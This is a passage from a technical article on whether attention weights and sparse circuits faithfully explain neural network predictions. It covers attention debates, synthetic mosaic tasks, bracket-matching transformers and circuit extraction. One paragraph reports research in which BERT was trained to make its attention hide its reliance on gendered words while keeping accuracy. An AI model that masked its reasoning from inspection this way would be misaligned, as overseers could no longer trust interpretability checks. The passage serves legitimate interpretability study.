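| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

*F1 scores from Wiegreffe and Pinter.*

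The simpler network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned for itself, so the original weights do contain information about which words are useful for the task. But this is evidence about the data, since a word can be a good clue to the label even if a particular model didn't use it, as with Chen and colleagues' linear models. For example, "dull" could be an excellent clue and get a large weight from the recurrent model, even if changing that weight made no difference to the prediction.

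### Does a second explanation refute the first?

Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the same negative prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, but that we shouldn't expect it to be the only one. A receipt that lists items at £4 and £6 is still correct even though items at £3 and £7 would also total £10. Similarly, the original attention weights correctly record how the model computed its average, even if other averages would have led to the same prediction.

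This reply answers the claim that alternative weights make the originals false, but it is a weaker defense of the claim that the prediction depended on the weights. In model B, any weights would give a 4% probability, so the weights were not the reason for it. The word "dull" could still have mattered, since replacing it with "wonderful" could change every hidden state. Jain and Wallace's shuffling experiments test whether predictions depend on the weights, but people who look at a heat map usually want to know whether the prediction depends on the words.

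The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the low correlations between attention weights and other importance measures convincing, and they confirmed that models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions. They say this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. Jain and Wallace conceded that a model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights. They also conceded that a prediction may have several sufficient explanations, in which case they think a model should highlight all of them.

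Later work questioned even the points of agreement. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, describes a 2021 comparison by Neely and colleagues in which established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. If these methods disagree, a low correlation between attention and one of them is poor evidence that attention is wrong. The survey also reports that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the task. Changing the attention weights after training does more damage in translation, or when a model compares two texts, than when it classifies a single text. Bibal and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack an agreed way to measure faithfulness. Nobody knows for certain which words a model should have relied on in a film review or hospital record, but synthetic tasks can avoid this problem because the relevant segment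 is known.

### Attention in large language models

A recurrent classifier from 2019 typically had one or two attention layers. A transformer has many, and each contains several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of weights. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, according to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), so there are 512 attention weights between one word and an earlier one. To make a single heat map, someone has to choose one head or combine them. Each layer also mixes information between words before the next layer calculates its weights. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a review, describes attention patterns in the deeper layers as particularly hard to interpret.

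A model can be trained to produce misleading attention weights even when it has many heads to inspect. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised the BERT head that gave gendered words the most attention, the highest attention from any head to those words fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001% in the surgeon task, while accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 97.1%.

Attention weights can also be nearly the same when a model succeeds and when it fails, even if nobody trained it to deceive. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a certain word, then compared the cases where it obeyed with those where it didn't. When the model chose its answer, the forbidden word in the instruction had an average attention weight of 0.012 in the cases where the model obeyed and 0.011 in those where it didn't. The words "Do not" had 0.006 in both. The paper calls attention a "routing"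 signal, meaning that a weight shows where information can flow but not what the model does with it. The reported weights are averages over all heads and layers, however, so a few heads could have behaved differently without changing the averages much.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention more broadly, on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They averaged the attention over all layers and heads and kept only the 20% of words (more exactly, tokens, which can be parts of words) with the most. Then they measured how much of the prediction survived:

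share kept = (score with only those words − score with no text) ÷ (score with the full text − score with no text)

For example, suppose a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive, 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, and 0.50 with no text. The full text raises the score by 0.28 over no text, and the two words alone raise it by 0.22, so the share kept is 0.22 ÷ 0.28, or 79%. Basu and Chakraborty repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of words and counted how often the high-attention words kept a larger share. They call this the win rate, and 50% is no better than chance.

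The win rates for four English tasks ranged from 44% to 95%. On short film reviews, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models. Serrano and Smith had found the opposite for recurrent networks, using a ranking test. Because the two tests differ, the switch to transformers may not fully explain the difference in results, but the older results can't be assumed to hold for transformers.

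The results also depended on how the researchers removed the other words. Deleting them leaves fragments unlike anything people write, so in a second version Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with text from other examples. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, it was 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement. For Qwen 2.5, another language model, both versions gave almost the same win rate on the sentence task, about 77%. When the two removal methods agree, it is much harder to attribute the result to strange inputs. Sun's general explanation for such disagreements is that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a substitute with its own assumptions.

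Even a high win rate means only that the chosen words preserve the prediction better than random words do. People also can't tell which explanations are faithful by looking at them. In three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty found essentially no correlation between the win rate and how closely the highlighted words matched those people had marked as important.

A developer who wants to show users an attention heat map would therefore have to test it on the model, task and prompt they plan to use. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention had a win rate of 73% with one prompt wording and 43% with another.

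## Can an accurate attention model focus on the wrong part of the input?

Attention is hard to test on real texts because nobody knows which words should matter and the encoder mixes information between them. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) avoids both problems by using an invented task in which exactly one part of each input decides the label, and a model that scores each part separately. Some of these models answered perfectly while giving the highest score to the wrong part in about three cases out of ten.

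### A task in which one segment decides the label

Each input is a mosaic of m segments. One, the foreground segment, belongs to the class the model must predict. The rest are background segments, which come from the same random source regardless of the class, so they contain no information about the label. In the image version, each mosaic has nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight come from seven other categories. During training, the model receives the correct label for each mosaic but not the position of the foreground photograph.

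The model has two parts. A focus network f scores each segment, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights a₁ to aₘ, as in the text classifiers. A classifier g then receives only the weighted average of the segments:

prediction = softmax(g(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₘxₘ))

Because the researchers know which segment is the foreground, they can check the focus network directly:

focus accuracy = share of mosaics in which f scores the foreground segment above every background segment

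A network that ranked nine segments at random would have a focus accuracy of 11%. The measure depends only on the ranking, so a foreground segment with 12% of the attention can count the same as one with 99%.

Pandey and colleagues argue that high focus accuracy justifies using the attention weights as an explanation. This is reasonable when the top weight is close to 1, since the classifier then receives almost nothing but that segment. But training rewards only correct labels, and Pandey and colleagues found three ways for a model to get the labels right with poor focus.

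### Right answers from the wrong segments

A model can treat one class as if it were background. Pandey and colleagues show this with three classes, where each segment is a point with two coordinates and the focus network adds the coordinates together. The table shows an invented example with nine segments, in which every background segment is at (0, 0).

| Class | Foreground segment | Its score | Its attention weight | Weighted average | Answer |
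|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | 6 | 98% | (5.9, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, −8) | −6 | 0.03% | (0, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | 6 | 98% | (2.9, 2.9) | 3 |

The class 2 segment scores lower than the background, so it contributes almost nothing to the average. The classifier can still learn to answer "class 2" whenever the average looks like background, and it is then always right even though the focus is wrong for one class in three.

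A better focus network exists in this example, because the first coordinate alone ranks all three classes above the background. The same was true of Pandey and colleagues' data, yet the linear focus network and linear classifier they trained on 200 mosaics reached 100% accuracy but only about 67% focus accuracy. They point out that the weights of such a model might attribute the label "dog" to a patch of blue sky.

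A wrong focus network and a wrong classifier can also compensate for each other. Suppose the three classes surround the background, at (6, 0), (0, 6) and (−3, −3). A linear focus network ranks segments along a single direction, and in any direction at least one class scores below the background. More training can't fix this, so a developer would need a more flexible focus network. But the classifier can still predict correctly if it can tell the resulting averages apart, however distorted they are. In Pandey and colleagues' example, the trained model again had 100% accuracy and about 67% focus accuracy.

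Finally, a strong classifier may succeed before the focus network has learned anything. Suppose an input has nine segments, each a single number with a standard deviation of 1. The eight background segments have a mean of 0, and the foreground segment has a mean of +9 in class A and −9 in class B. Uniform attention gives every segment a weight of 1/9, so the average has a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of √9 ÷ 9, or 1/3. Both means are three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that checks whether the average is above zero is right 99.9% of the time.

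A slight drift in the focus network can then make it favour the wrong segments with almost no loss of accuracy. If it scores each segment at 0.02 times its value, a typical foreground segment in class B gets 9.5% of the attention, while each background segment gets about 11.3%. The model still answers correctly more than 99% of the time, even though its focus is wrong for essentially every mosaic in class B. Pandey and colleagues trained a model like this with a two-layer classifier on six classes. It reached 100% accuracy but only about 70% focus accuracy, and in three of the classes it tended to rank background segments above the foreground.

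Averaging works here because the foreground value is large and there are only nine segments. With 900 segments, the foreground would shift the average by only 0.01, against a standard deviation of 0.033, and the same classifier would be right just 62% of the time. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) proves a general result for a related task, detecting whether a few segments contain a signal. As the number of segments L grows, the signal strength must grow in proportion to √L for averaging to work, while attention can in principle work with slightly more than √(2 log L). For 10,000 segments, √L is 100 and √(2 log L) is about 4.3.

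High accuracy is therefore better evidence of good focus when inputs are long and the signal is weak, but it can't rule out a model that treats one class as background. Training can also move the focus in the wrong direction. In Barnfield and colleagues' model, attention starts as plain averaging and begins to favour some segments after two training steps. Under some combinations of learning rates, signal strength and class balance, it learns to give the segments that contain the signal lower scores than the rest.

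### Why training leaves the focus unfinished

*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) uses the same task to study what a model gains from improving its focus. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, the probability of the correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10a)), where a is the attention weight of the foreground segment. When a is 0.5, the probability is already 99.3%. Raising a to 1 would increase it only to 99.995%, so the model would gain almost nothing from a better focus.

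An alternative called hard attention gives the classifier one segment instead of an average. During training, the model picks that segment at random, with probabilities equal to the attention weights. If a is 0.5, the classifier gets a background segment half the time and can only guess, so a better focus still brings a large improvement. However, both networks learn slowly at the start of training, because with nine segments a is about 1/9, and about eight of every nine segments that reach the classifier are useless.

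Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore use a hybrid that starts with ordinary attention and switches to hard attention later. They count a case as a success only if the model gives a high score, above 0.8 in most of their experiments, to both the correct class and the foreground segment. On mosaics of five images, ordinary attention succeeded in 37.1% of cases and the hybrid in 59.0%, while their accuracies were 75.3% and 76.6%. A method that needs more computation, because it classifies every segment separately and then averages the predictions, succeeded in 62.0%. The hybrid did not help on mosaics of 20 images drawn from a collection with more categories, where it succeeded in 66.8% of cases and ordinary attention in 67.0%.

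### Does sparse attention help?

Pandey and colleagues noticed that when the model's focus was wrong but its answer was right, it had usually spread its attention over several segments. This suggests that making attention sparse, by concentrating it on a few segments, could help. They tried penalizing spread-out weights, and they tried replacing softmax with either sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, or spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the square of the score. They also tried hard attention. The table compares the results for the photographs and for a synthetic dataset of points.

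| Type of attention | Photographs: accuracy | Photographs: focus accuracy | Points: accuracy | Points: focus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 77.8% |
| Softmax with penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 99.1% | 77.3% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 98.6% | 77.1% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 96.2% | 71.8% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 97.3% | 12.1% |

*Results from Pandey and colleagues for models that average the raw segments.*

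On the photographs, sparsemax raised focus accuracy by more than 11 percentage points while prediction accuracy hardly changed, which shows that prediction accuracy is a poor measure of focus. But the gain disappeared when the models averaged the output of a hidden layer, as most practical attention models do. Focus accuracy was then 86.2% with softmax and 85.5% with sparsemax. On the points, no sparse method beat softmax when the models averaged the raw segments. When they averaged the output of a hidden layer, the best alternative, spherical softmax, reached 89.1%, compared with 87.0% for softmax.

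The mixed results make sense because the models fail in different ways. Sparsity should help when averaging is the problem, since a model that can use only one or two segments can't average all nine. It doesn't help when a model treats class 2 as background, because the model can pick a single background segment and still predict class 2.

The 12.1% for hard attention on the points is no better than chance, and it is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 97.3%. When predicting, a hard-attention model classifies only its top-scoring segment, and a background segment contains no information about the label. With three equally common classes, such a model could be right at most 12.1% + 33.3% = 45.4% of the time. One of the two reported figures must come from a different calculation, so the result is weak evidence about hard attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy's figures are more consistent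 with each other. On their mosaics of 20 images from the smaller set of categories, hard attention had an accuracy of 42.1% and both focused and predicted correctly in 1.9% of cases.

In text models, sparse attention is also hard to interpret because each hidden state mixes information from many words. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks and transformers on three text classification tasks. Many words influenced each hidden state, with or without sparse attention, so a short list of important hidden states did not give a short list of important words. When they increased the sparsity on film reviews, the attention weights agreed less with other measures of each word's importance. They suspect that sparse attention causes the encoder to spread information across more hidden states. They accept that the other measures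 are not a definitive standard.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduce the mixing between words by adding gates to every attention layer of a transformer. Each gate can switch off the connection between two words. They train the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its next-word prediction error near a fixed target. After this training, OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter language model, kept only 0.44% of its connections, and its average loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

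The circuits in these models, the subsets of components that carry out a particular task, had up to 100 times fewer connections, which makes them much easier to study. But the extra training produces a new model, and an explanation of it may not apply to the original. Draye and colleagues also measured the size of the circuits but not whether the remaining attention falls on the words that determine the answer.

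### Attention in image captions

Pandey and colleagues also found some evidence in attention's favour outside their synthetic task. They examined a model that writes image captions one word at a time, with attention over 196 patches of the image. Whenever it wrote a word such as "dog", they compared its attention map with the box people had drawn around the dog. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the map and the box don't overlap. The average was 0.54, compared with 0.24 for a map of 20 random patches.

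This comparison makes attention look more accurate than it is, because a spread-out map gets a fairly high cosine wherever the object is. In Pandey and colleagues' example, the object is in one quarter of an image, and a "bad" attention model gives the four quarters weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. That model scores about 0.6, while picking one quarter at random scores 0.25 on average. A fairer test keeps only the 20 patches with the most attention, and these scored 0.43, compared with 0.24 for 20 random patches.

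Liu, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *Attention Correctness in Neural Image Captioning*, had already compared the same type of model with uniform attention. They measured the share of attention that fell inside the box, which was 0.52 when the model wrote its own captions, compared with 0.40 for uniform attention. When they made the model produce captions written by people, the figures were 0.38 and 0.32. The difference was clearest for small objects, where the model's attention scored 0.25 and uniform attention 0.12. So attention favours the object the word names, but much of it falls elsewhere.

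Neither study can show whether the captions depended on those objects. A model might write "surfboard" because it detected waves. An attention map that highlighted the waves would then be faithful but score badly.

### Comparing attention with the rule, or with the model

Focus accuracy has the same limitation. It compares attention with the rule that generated the data, but a faithful explanation has to match what the model used. To test whether the model used the foreground segment, we can replace it with another background segment and see whether the answer changes.

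In the example where the model treats class 2 as background, the replacement makes no difference to a class 2 mosaic. The weighted average stays at (0, 0), and the model still predicts "class 2". The low weight on the foreground segment therefore correctly reflects that the model did not use that segment, but focus accuracy counts this as a failure of the explanation.

They are not a complete explanation either. Replacing any one background segment with another also leaves the answer unchanged, so none of the segments with the most attention was necessary on its own. But swapping in a class 1 segment changes the answer to "class 1". The prediction depended on the absence of class 1 and class 3 segments, which a heat map cannot show.

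The averaging example gives the opposite result. Replacing a foreground segment of +9 moves the average from about 1 to about 0, which makes the answer random. Replacing a background segment typically changes the average by less than 0.2 and rarely affects the answer. The prediction therefore depended on the foreground segment, although all nine segments had the same weight. With the slight drift in the focus network, the foreground segment in class B even had the lowest weight. The attention weights are misleading about the model here because they don't include the size of the values they multiply, as in Pruthi and colleagues' model with enlarged pronouns.

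Much of the research on explanations judges them against the rule that determines the labels in the data. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 50 works that use synthetic datasets. It accepts such datasets as a test of faithfulness if the way they were generated defines exactly one reason for each label. The mosaics meet this condition because only the foreground segment determines the label. However, a model can still be perfectly accurate even if it doesn't use that segment for some classes.

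*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) recognises the difficulty but doesn't fully avoid it. The paper is about class activation maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that support a predicted class. It acknowledges that the correct explanation depends on the model and is unknown for real photographs. Its own test places one of six geometric shapes on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and assumes that an accurate network relies on the region with the shape. The assumption is more plausible here than for photographs, where birds may always appear in front of trees. But a network could still be accurate if it recognised only five of the shapes and gave the sixth as its default answer.

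Like Chen and colleagues' biologist, a radiologist who uses attention to find a lesion needs to judge the attention against the data, while an auditor who asks why the model diagnosed cancer needs to judge it against the model's behaviour.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explicitly choose the auditor's standard. They measure a part's importance by how much the output changes when they remove it. They apply this measure to FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds whose species depends on parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The training data already include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings is a familiar kind of input. The standard also works for inaccurate models, including one of theirs with an F1 score of 0.63.

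When they turned the birds into silhouettes and tested six explanation methods, the best overlap with the measured importance was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect. On a table of three numerical features, the gradient method reached 0.98. That result is less impressive than it looks, because for this dataset they defined importance as the change in output when a feature falls by a hundredth of its range, which is almost what a gradient measures. Even when the standard is based on the model, researchers must still choose how to change the input, and some choices favour particular methods.

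Pandey and colleagues trained their models only on mosaics that contained a foreground segment, so removing that segment may produce an input unlike any in the training data. A researcher could add training mosaics made entirely of background and label them "none". This would also prevent a model from treating class 2 as background, since it would have to distinguish class 2 from "none". But it would change the model that the researcher set out to explain.

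Pandey and colleagues call their task "cartoon-like". It uses one attention layer and keeps each segment's information separate until the final average, so it leaves out the mixing that complicates attention in transformers. Also, only one segment in the task is relevant to the label. In ordinary photographs, the sky is evidence for a plane and water for a ship. An accurate model may rely on both the object and its surroundings, so researchers have no single correct segment to compare its attention with.

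## Can a transformer's algorithm be read from its weights and attention patterns?

Researchers who look inside a transformer often want to know its algorithm, the steps that lead from the input to the prediction, and not just which part of the input mattered. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied whether examining one part of a transformer at a time, which they call a myopic method, can reveal its algorithm. They used a task with a textbook algorithm, so they knew what to look for.

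An attention pattern is the grid of attention weights from each position to the positions before it. Each attention head uses three weight matrices to turn a hidden state into a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two positions is the product of one position's query and the other's key. The head then averages the values.

### Matching brackets with and without a stack

The task is to continue a string of brackets in which every opening bracket has a closing bracket of the same type, in the right order. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. Computer scientists call a set of such strings a Dyck language and use it as a simple stand-in for the nested structure of sentences and computer programs.

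The textbook way to match brackets uses a stack, a list that allows changes only at its end. A program adds each opening bracket to the stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket arrives. After "([]", the stack contains only "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")". A transformer that worked this way might put nearly all its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen stack-like attention patterns in trained transformers, and others had designed a transformer that produces them.

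But a transformer can also solve the task without looking for the unmatched bracket. Suppose the value of each closing bracket is the negative of the value of its opening bracket:

- "(" is (1, 0) and ")" is (−1, 0)
- "[" is (0, 1) and "]" is (0, −1)

In "([]", the values of the two square brackets cancel out, so the total is (1, 0), the value of the unmatched "(". Uniform attention divides this total by three, which doesn't change its direction.

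| | Weight on "(" | Weight on "[" | Weight on "]" | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like attention | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Uniform attention | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | (1/3, 0) |

With only these four values, the model could not distinguish "([" from "[(", since both add up to (1, 1). The values must therefore also depend on how deeply each bracket is nested. If each level has its own pair of numbers, "([" leaves a round bracket at level 1 and a square one at level 2, and "[(" leaves the opposite. The rest of the network can then find the deepest unclosed bracket.

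The prediction after "([]" depends on the first bracket, because changing it to "[" changes the answer to "]", while changing the matched pair from "[]" to "()" makes no difference. Yet uniform attention gives all three brackets the same weight. Accounting for the size of the values would have exposed Pruthi and colleagues' enlarged pronouns, but it doesn't help here because all three values have length 1. We can see the answer only by adding the values together.

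Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention can handle bracket strings of any length. It needs a special token at the start, because otherwise uniform attention would give a string and the same string written twice the same average. When they kept the attention uniform and trained the rest of the network, the model was more than 99% accurate.

### The balance condition

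Uniform attention is one of many solutions. To describe the others, Wen and colleagues derive what they call the balance condition. For any matching pair of brackets,

score of the opening bracket − score of the closing bracket = a constant that does not depend on which closing bracket comes last in the string

The last bracket matters because it supplies the query. Softmax turns a fixed difference between two scores into a fixed ratio between two attention weights, so the condition means that the two brackets in a pair always receive attention in the same ratio. Their values can then cancel even if they differ in size. For instance, if the closing bracket's value vector is half as long as the opening bracket's, the closing bracket needs twice the attention. The condition does not require the unmatched bracket to get more attention than any other.

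Their first theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. It assumes that every bracket contributes something to the result and that layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, follows the second attention layer. Under these assumptions, any transformer that predicts as well as possible on strings of every length must satisfy the balance condition. Conversely, the condition is sufficient if the first layer's outputs are different enough (linearly independent at each depth) and a six-layer feed-forward network processes the result.

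The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, an argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string many times. Inserting matched pairs into a string with an unmatched bracket doesn't change the right answer, since matched pairs are irrelevant to what comes next. But if each pair adds even a small amount to the total, enough pairs will outweigh the unmatched bracket.

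For example, suppose the total starts at (1, 0) if the unmatched bracket is round and (0, 1) if it is square, and every matched pair adds (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs, the totals are (101, 100) and (100, 101). Once the model rescales them to a length of 1, they are about (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711). The difference shrinks as the string grows, so at some length the model can no longer give the two strings different answers. The model avoids this only if each pair adds exactly zero.

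No real model is perfect at every length, so a second theorem covers models that are nearly perfect on strings of length N. In these models, a matched pair's effect, relative to the size of the total, is at most a constant divided by N. But to count as nearly perfect on strings of 33 brackets, with two types of bracket and equal chances of opening and closing, a model would need an average squared error below 10⁻³⁹. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about a trained model that is right 97% of the time.

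### The same weights in different networks

Unlike attention patterns, a transformer's weight matrices together determine what it does with every input. But Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers that compute different things can have an identical weight matrix, so nobody could tell them apart by studying that matrix alone.

The proof starts with a large transformer whose weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. It has four times as many layers as the smaller target transformer, and wider ones. Pruning the large transformer, by setting some weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged, is enough to make it closely approximate the target. This works because a few random numbers can be added to approximate almost any weight. For example, to get a weight of 0.62 from 0.91, −0.35, 0.48 and −0.29, we can keep the first and last and delete the others. Having more random numbers makes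 the approximation better.

Half of the large network's layers are enough to imitate a transformer. Pruning makes the rest pass their input on unchanged, and these layers can be anywhere in the network. So for any matrix we choose, we can make its layer one of these and prune the others to imitate either of two different transformers, with the chosen matrix identical in both pruned networks.

The network that detects the number 5 is a much smaller example of this. It computes ReLU(A − B) at the end. Changing that to ReLU(A) would make it detect every whole number above 4, even with all its earlier weights unchanged. The theorem shows that this can happen with any matrix and any pair of transformers, within limits on the size of their weights. But it proves only that such networks exist. Nobody trains a transformer by pruning random weights, so the theorem doesn't show how often a single matrix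 would mislead someone in practice.

### What trained transformers learned

Wen and colleagues tested whether training favours the stack over other solutions. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to predict closing brackets in strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the learning rate, how the model represented positions, and its random starting weights.

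The researchers measured this variation on one string of 16 brackets by adding up the squared differences between two models' attention patterns. Across 40 random starting points, the average was 2.20 for models with information about positions and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for two randomly generated patterns. Models can differ by much more than random patterns do, because random patterns spread their attention widely. Two models that each put all their attention on a different bracket in every row would differ by about 30. When the researchers fixed the first layer to output only type and depth, the variation fell to 0.24, but most of the patterns still weren't stack-like.

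The models did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, so they had not learned a fully general algorithm, with or without a stack. Models that came closer to satisfying the balance condition tended to do better. Wen and colleagues then penalized the models during training whenever adding nested pairs of brackets to the front of a string changed their output. This made the models more balanced and more accurate on long strings. But the penalty also directly teaches a model to ignore matched pairs, which it must do to handle long strings, so balance in the attention layer may not fully explain the improvement. Still, a measure combining the second layer's queries, keys and values helped predict where the models would fail, while the attention pattern alone did not.

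This is consistent with how Wen and colleagues describe the scope of their results. They write that their findings do not contradict research that seeks a circuit-level understanding of a particular model. They also do not rule out readable attention patterns, though they suspect such patterns are uncommon.

### Training transformers with few connections

Tracing a whole circuit is difficult in an ordinary transformer because each unit connects to thousands of others and often does several jobs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by training transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

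They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (individual activations) that could still do it. They replaced the remaining nodes with their average activations (mean ablation). The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those from ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting text. The quotation mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One of its channels represents the type of quotation mark that opened the string, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string.

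Another circuit determines whether to close a list with "]" or "]]", and it uses nearly uniform attention, much like the solution to the bracket task. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text and treats a higher average as deeper nesting. For example, two open brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40 tokens, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket over 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would treat a very long nested list as flat. The complete model did, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the model to close a flat list with "]]" by adding a misleading code comment.

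The researchers used the circuit to find errors they had not searched for when they extracted it, which is good evidence that it describes something the full model does. The result also shows that uniform attention need not prevent an explanation if we know what the model is averaging. But the explanation is less compact than it sounds, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

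Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to use the method to build or fully explain the most capable models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid this extra computation by approximating each weight matrix of an existing model as the product of two sparse matrices. They found smaller circuits than competing methods did, including in a 27-billion-parameter model in which they replaced one matrix.

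Sparsity alone may not make circuits simpler, though. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from image transformers after training. The circuits for recognising particular classes, such as alligators, then contained far fewer weights, but only because the whole model did. They had slightly more nodes than the dense model's circuits, which contained 15% of all nodes on average. This is consistent with the OpenAI study, whose models were sparse for much of their training and so could learn to work with few connections.

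### Readable circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit that performs a task well may not be the one the full model uses. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then compared the circuits with the full models and found four problems.

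The search found a circuit even for a nonsense task. The ordinary task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name was female. In the nonsense task, the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was harder, but a method that only uncovered what the model already did should have failed on it.

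The circuit for the ordinary task also used attention differently from the full model. One head attended strongly from the last word to the name in the full model but attended uniformly in the circuit, where the right information still got through because the remaining values were large only for names. Again, two mechanisms produced the same output, but in this case the circuit was supposed to explain the model.

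Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit than in the full model. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit. Someone who read only the circuit would have misdescribed what these nodes do in the full model.

Finally, circuits could fail on new inputs that the full model handled well. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the gender opposite to the second person's. Drori tested prompts in which both people had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second name. But many of the 77 searches that found an accurate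 circuit had found one that almost always chose the wrong pronoun on these prompts.

One cause may be layer normalisation. Removing nodes shrinks the total activation, so the model scales up whatever is left, and a few nodes can then have the effect of many. When Drori kept the scaling at the full model's level, the circuits became much larger. They did better on the same-gender prompts in one model but worse in another.

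Drori blames the circuit search, not sparse training. The criticism may apply less strongly to the OpenAI circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This made the circuits smaller, and Drori later thought using averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits were "not fully faithful" by a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, a researcher should be able to replace an irrelevant node with any value it takes in ordinary text, and to swap values that supposedly mean the same thing. Their circuits often failed the second test, and early results suggested that the first was much harder to pass than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues argued that unrealistic averages should usually make a circuit look worse, not better. Drori's nonsense task is a reason to doubt this when a search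 can choose which nodes to remove.

In the comments on Drori's post, one researcher called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns had changed "very crisp", but reported that using averages had generally given smaller circuits in their own team's experiments. Another, who had seen similar problems, suggested that if removing some nodes pushes the prediction one way and removing others pushes it back, a search can find a combination that gives almost any answer. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, to try to make the circuit fail. A circuit that works only because of one convenient combination would fail this test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) includes adversarial removal in a method for splitting a model's weights into simpler components.

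Zhang also changed the search so that the circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and layer normalisation could not amplify the remaining nodes beyond the full model's scale. To check the results, Zhang restored some of the pruned weights. Restoring those in a class's original circuit repaired most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. This supports the claim that the circuits contained what the predictions depended on, but it does not show that anyone can read them. Researchers have yet to show whether OpenAI's sparse models would still have much smaller circuits under similar rules.

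Another option is to leave the rest of the model intact and study one weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech". To test a rule, they switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and calculated

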